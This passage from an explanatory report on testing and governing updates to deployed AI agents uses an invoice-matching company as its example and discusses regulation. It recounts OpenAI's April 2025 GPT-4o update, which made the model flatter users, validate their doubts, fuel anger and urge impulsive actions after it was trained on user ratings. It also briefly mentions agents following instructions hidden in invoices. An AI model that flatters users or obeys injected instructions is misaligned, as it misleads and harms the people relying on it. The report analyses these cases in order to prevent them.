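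The engineers should run the old version again before blaming the new model, because an agent can give different answers on the same invoice. If every invoice had an independent 3% chance of going wrong, two runs of the same version would differ about as much as these two versions do, with about 12 invoices going from right to wrong and about 12 from wrong to right. The engineers can run the ten invoices five more times on each version to find out which errors are real regressions.

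The totals are also weak evidence that the new version is better overall. The two versions disagree on 22 invoices, and 12 of those favour the new one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 83% of the time (McNemar's test). But if the company had decided beforehand to report large payments separately, and all ten disagreements there went against the new version, the chance of that result with equally good versions would be about one in 1,000.

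The company should therefore require an update to keep total errors within a set limit and to show no confirmed regression on a list of critical cases. A random sample of 400 invoices may contain few large payments, so the company should choose the invoices for this list separately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A list of critical cases helps only with problems that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that passed its tests but was withdrawn in less than a week. The update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

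The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. In a live comparison, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and no one explicitly raised sycophancy during hands-on testing. No release test measured it, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI weighed the good results against its testers' unease and released the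 update because users had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The live comparison was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that OpenAI had just added to training. A flattering model would do well in both the training and the comparison. Testing with more users would probably have produced the same result. The invoice company could make a similar mistake if it adjusted its agent to win more approvals from clerks and then cited the approval rate as proof of improvement.

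OpenAI changed its criteria afterwards. The tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for invented facts and deception mainly tracked progress. OpenAI committed to blocking releases over invented facts, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or a tester's judgement and the live comparison looked good. It also promised to add a sycophancy test, offer an optional early trial to users who want to give feedback, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

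OpenAI did not publish test scores or the number of testers, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning was. A vague objection need not block a release on its own, but it could trigger a specific test. For example, testers could write 100 messages in which the user is plainly mistaken and count how often each version agrees.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT within a year. A business using ChatGPT during that time would have received a changed system under the same name about every ten weeks.

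### Three small changes to Claude Code

The decline in Anthropic's coding agent in spring 2026 shows how much can change without a new model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on users' complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic explained the causes. Anthropic traced them to three changes in the software and settings around the model:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of ability.
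- On 26 March it released code to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it at every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it was doing something.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more.

The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Weeks of testing the word limits showed no decline. When Anthropic later removed instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. The table above therefore requires a full test for a single new instruction.

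Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the agent's standing instructions. It has also added waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce ability. Gradual rollouts limit the damage from faults and make them easier to trace. The three changes had affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The invoice company should introduce changes one at a time where it can. It also has to test the whole version that will go live, because OpenAI's changes had each looked fine alone.

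### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators have a method for avoiding a new approval for every update. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of future changes along with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

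- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer plans
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control the risks.

Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, explains that under the current guidance, from August 2025, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in its approved plan without a new application, provided it follows the plan exactly. If an update misses its performance criteria, the plan does not cover it. The guidance is not binding, but selling a device that deviates from its approved plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can have such devices seized.

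The invoice company could write a short plan of the same kind for the finance director to approve. The plan might let engineers add new supplier layouts and reword reports if the agent passes the quick regression test, and adopt the provider's next model if the agent passes the full test with no regression on the critical cases. The FDA would probably reject "the next model" as too vague, since it wants plans to name specific changes and nobody outside the provider knows what the next model will contain. A business can be more flexible where errors do little harm, but its safety then depends almost entirely on its tests.

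Under another FDA rule, a manufacturer that seeks approval by comparing its product with an older device that has a change plan must use the version of that device the FDA approved before any changes under the plan. The invoice company should likewise compare each update with the last version that had a full release decision. If it compared each version only with the one before and tolerated a rise of up to 0.5 percentage points in the error rate, five updates that each added 0.4 points would all pass, even though together they would raise the error rate from 1.5% to 3.5%.

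### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems. Before release, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. Whoever made the change may also become the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties.

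*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's personnel department then starts using the system to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification if they were not anticipated in the original assessment.

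Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its job openings, retrain it on the past year's applications or lower the score an applicant needs. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. CERRE leaves these cases open, because much depends on what the first assessment covered. A provider can therefore avoid some later reassessments by covering a wide range of changes at the start. The FDA has to approve such a range beforehand, but for most of the listed uses the provider does the assessment itself and needs no regulator's approval for the range.

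The definition also fits poorly when several systems work together. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system, as its change plan allows, to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward alarms may then get worse, because their vendor tested them with the old scores. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, but the hospital's procedure as a whole has changed. A deployer is better placed than either vendor to notice this, so it should test the systems together whenever one of them changes.

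The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the term when CERRE wrote in June 2026. Lawyers have given different cut-off dates for the exemption for older, unmodified systems. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published*, written before the amendment took effect, gives 2 August 2026, while Orrick's summary gives 2 December 2027. A bank that plans to rely on the exemption should check the final text.

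### Automated gates

Companies that change their systems every day can have software test each version and decide whether to release it. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes an automated gate for a marketing assistant that had not yet reached customers. The gate measures task success, response time, safety, whether the assistant keeps track of a conversation, and whether it cites sources when it should. It promotes a version that meets all five targets and rolls back one that falls below 70% of any target. It holds anything in between for engineers to examine.

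In 38 runs over four weeks, the gate promoted 36 versions, held none and rolled back two. Both rolled-back versions had a task success rate of 100%, but they cited sources in only half of the cases that required them. A gate that checked only task success and speed would have promoted them. Each additional test took about six seconds, so the invoice company could test 400 invoices in about 40 minutes after every change.

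The study provides less evidence about regressions. The two rejected versions were the first two tested, so the gate never stopped a version for being worse than its predecessor. Because its targets are fixed, task success could also fall from 100% to 80% without stopping a release. Task success did fall as low as 91.5%, which Maiorano attributes to harder questions as the test set grew from 59 to 133 cases. That is plausible, but nobody reran a fixed set of cases to check.

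The gate also passed poor answers. An AI judge rejected 9 of 40 answers that the gate had accepted, for faults such as cut-off text and invented product features. Two people rated the same sample of 60 passed and failed answers. One agreed with the gate slightly more often than chance, and the other no more often than chance. But the gate caught slow responses and wrong internal routes, which nobody could detect by reading an answer.

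Some changes improve one measure and damage another, so a gate needs a separate limit for each. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) deliberately altered the instructions of a system that sorts customer requests. One alteration raised the number of correctly sorted requests from 17 to 21 out of 60 but lowered the number that complied with policy from 58 to 53, and the gate blocked it. Because the faults were planted and the samples were small, the result shows that the rule works as designed but not how often it would catch a natural fault.

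A gate of this kind would have stopped the GPT-4o update only if it had included a test for sycophancy. It seems sensible to let a gate block any version but promote one automatically only if the approved change plan covers the change and the company can easily reverse it. Someone should still read a sample of the new version's answers.

### Keeping an old version

A gate can roll back only to a version that still exists. Many businesses therefore pin their model, requesting an exact version instead of the one the provider currently recommends. Pinning keeps test results relevant for longer and lets the company choose when to change. As described earlier, some teams keep an old model in use because upgrades break their workflows. The *LLM Readiness Harness* experiments show how this can happen. With the same instructions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.39 for how closely its answers to finance questions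 followed their sources, while the older GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.78. Their scores were much closer on scientific claims. Maiorano suspects that the instructions did not suit the newer model and that the automated measure penalised paraphrasing.

Pinning a model version does not protect against every change. Anthropic's three changes affected users of its coding agent, but not businesses that called the same models through its API from their own software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes another source of change, three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company deploying the model should therefore rerun a small set of fixed cases every day, even when nobody has announced a change.

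An old version may also have known weaknesses, such as following instructions hidden in an invoice. If the fix only changes ordinary software, such as the program that opens attachments, the company can install it after a quick regression test without changing the model. If the fix comes only with a new model, a full test might take two weeks, but the company can install the model at once and require clerks to approve every payment until the test is finished. That takes about 175 extra hours of clerks' time, or 7,000 euros, which is much less than one misdirected payment of 20,000 euros.

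Providers eventually retire old models, and a company using one then has to switch even if the successor fails the company's tests. Switching takes more work for businesses that have trained a model on their own data. Pan and colleagues report that teams often avoid such training, partly because they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed.

The company can pin a version and still prepare to replace it. When a successor appears, the company can run it in shadow mode beside the old one and collect paired results for a month or two. If the successor fails, the company still has time to rewrite the instructions or try another provider. A company that waits for the retirement notice may have to choose between using a model it has barely tested and matching 10,000 invoices a month by hand.
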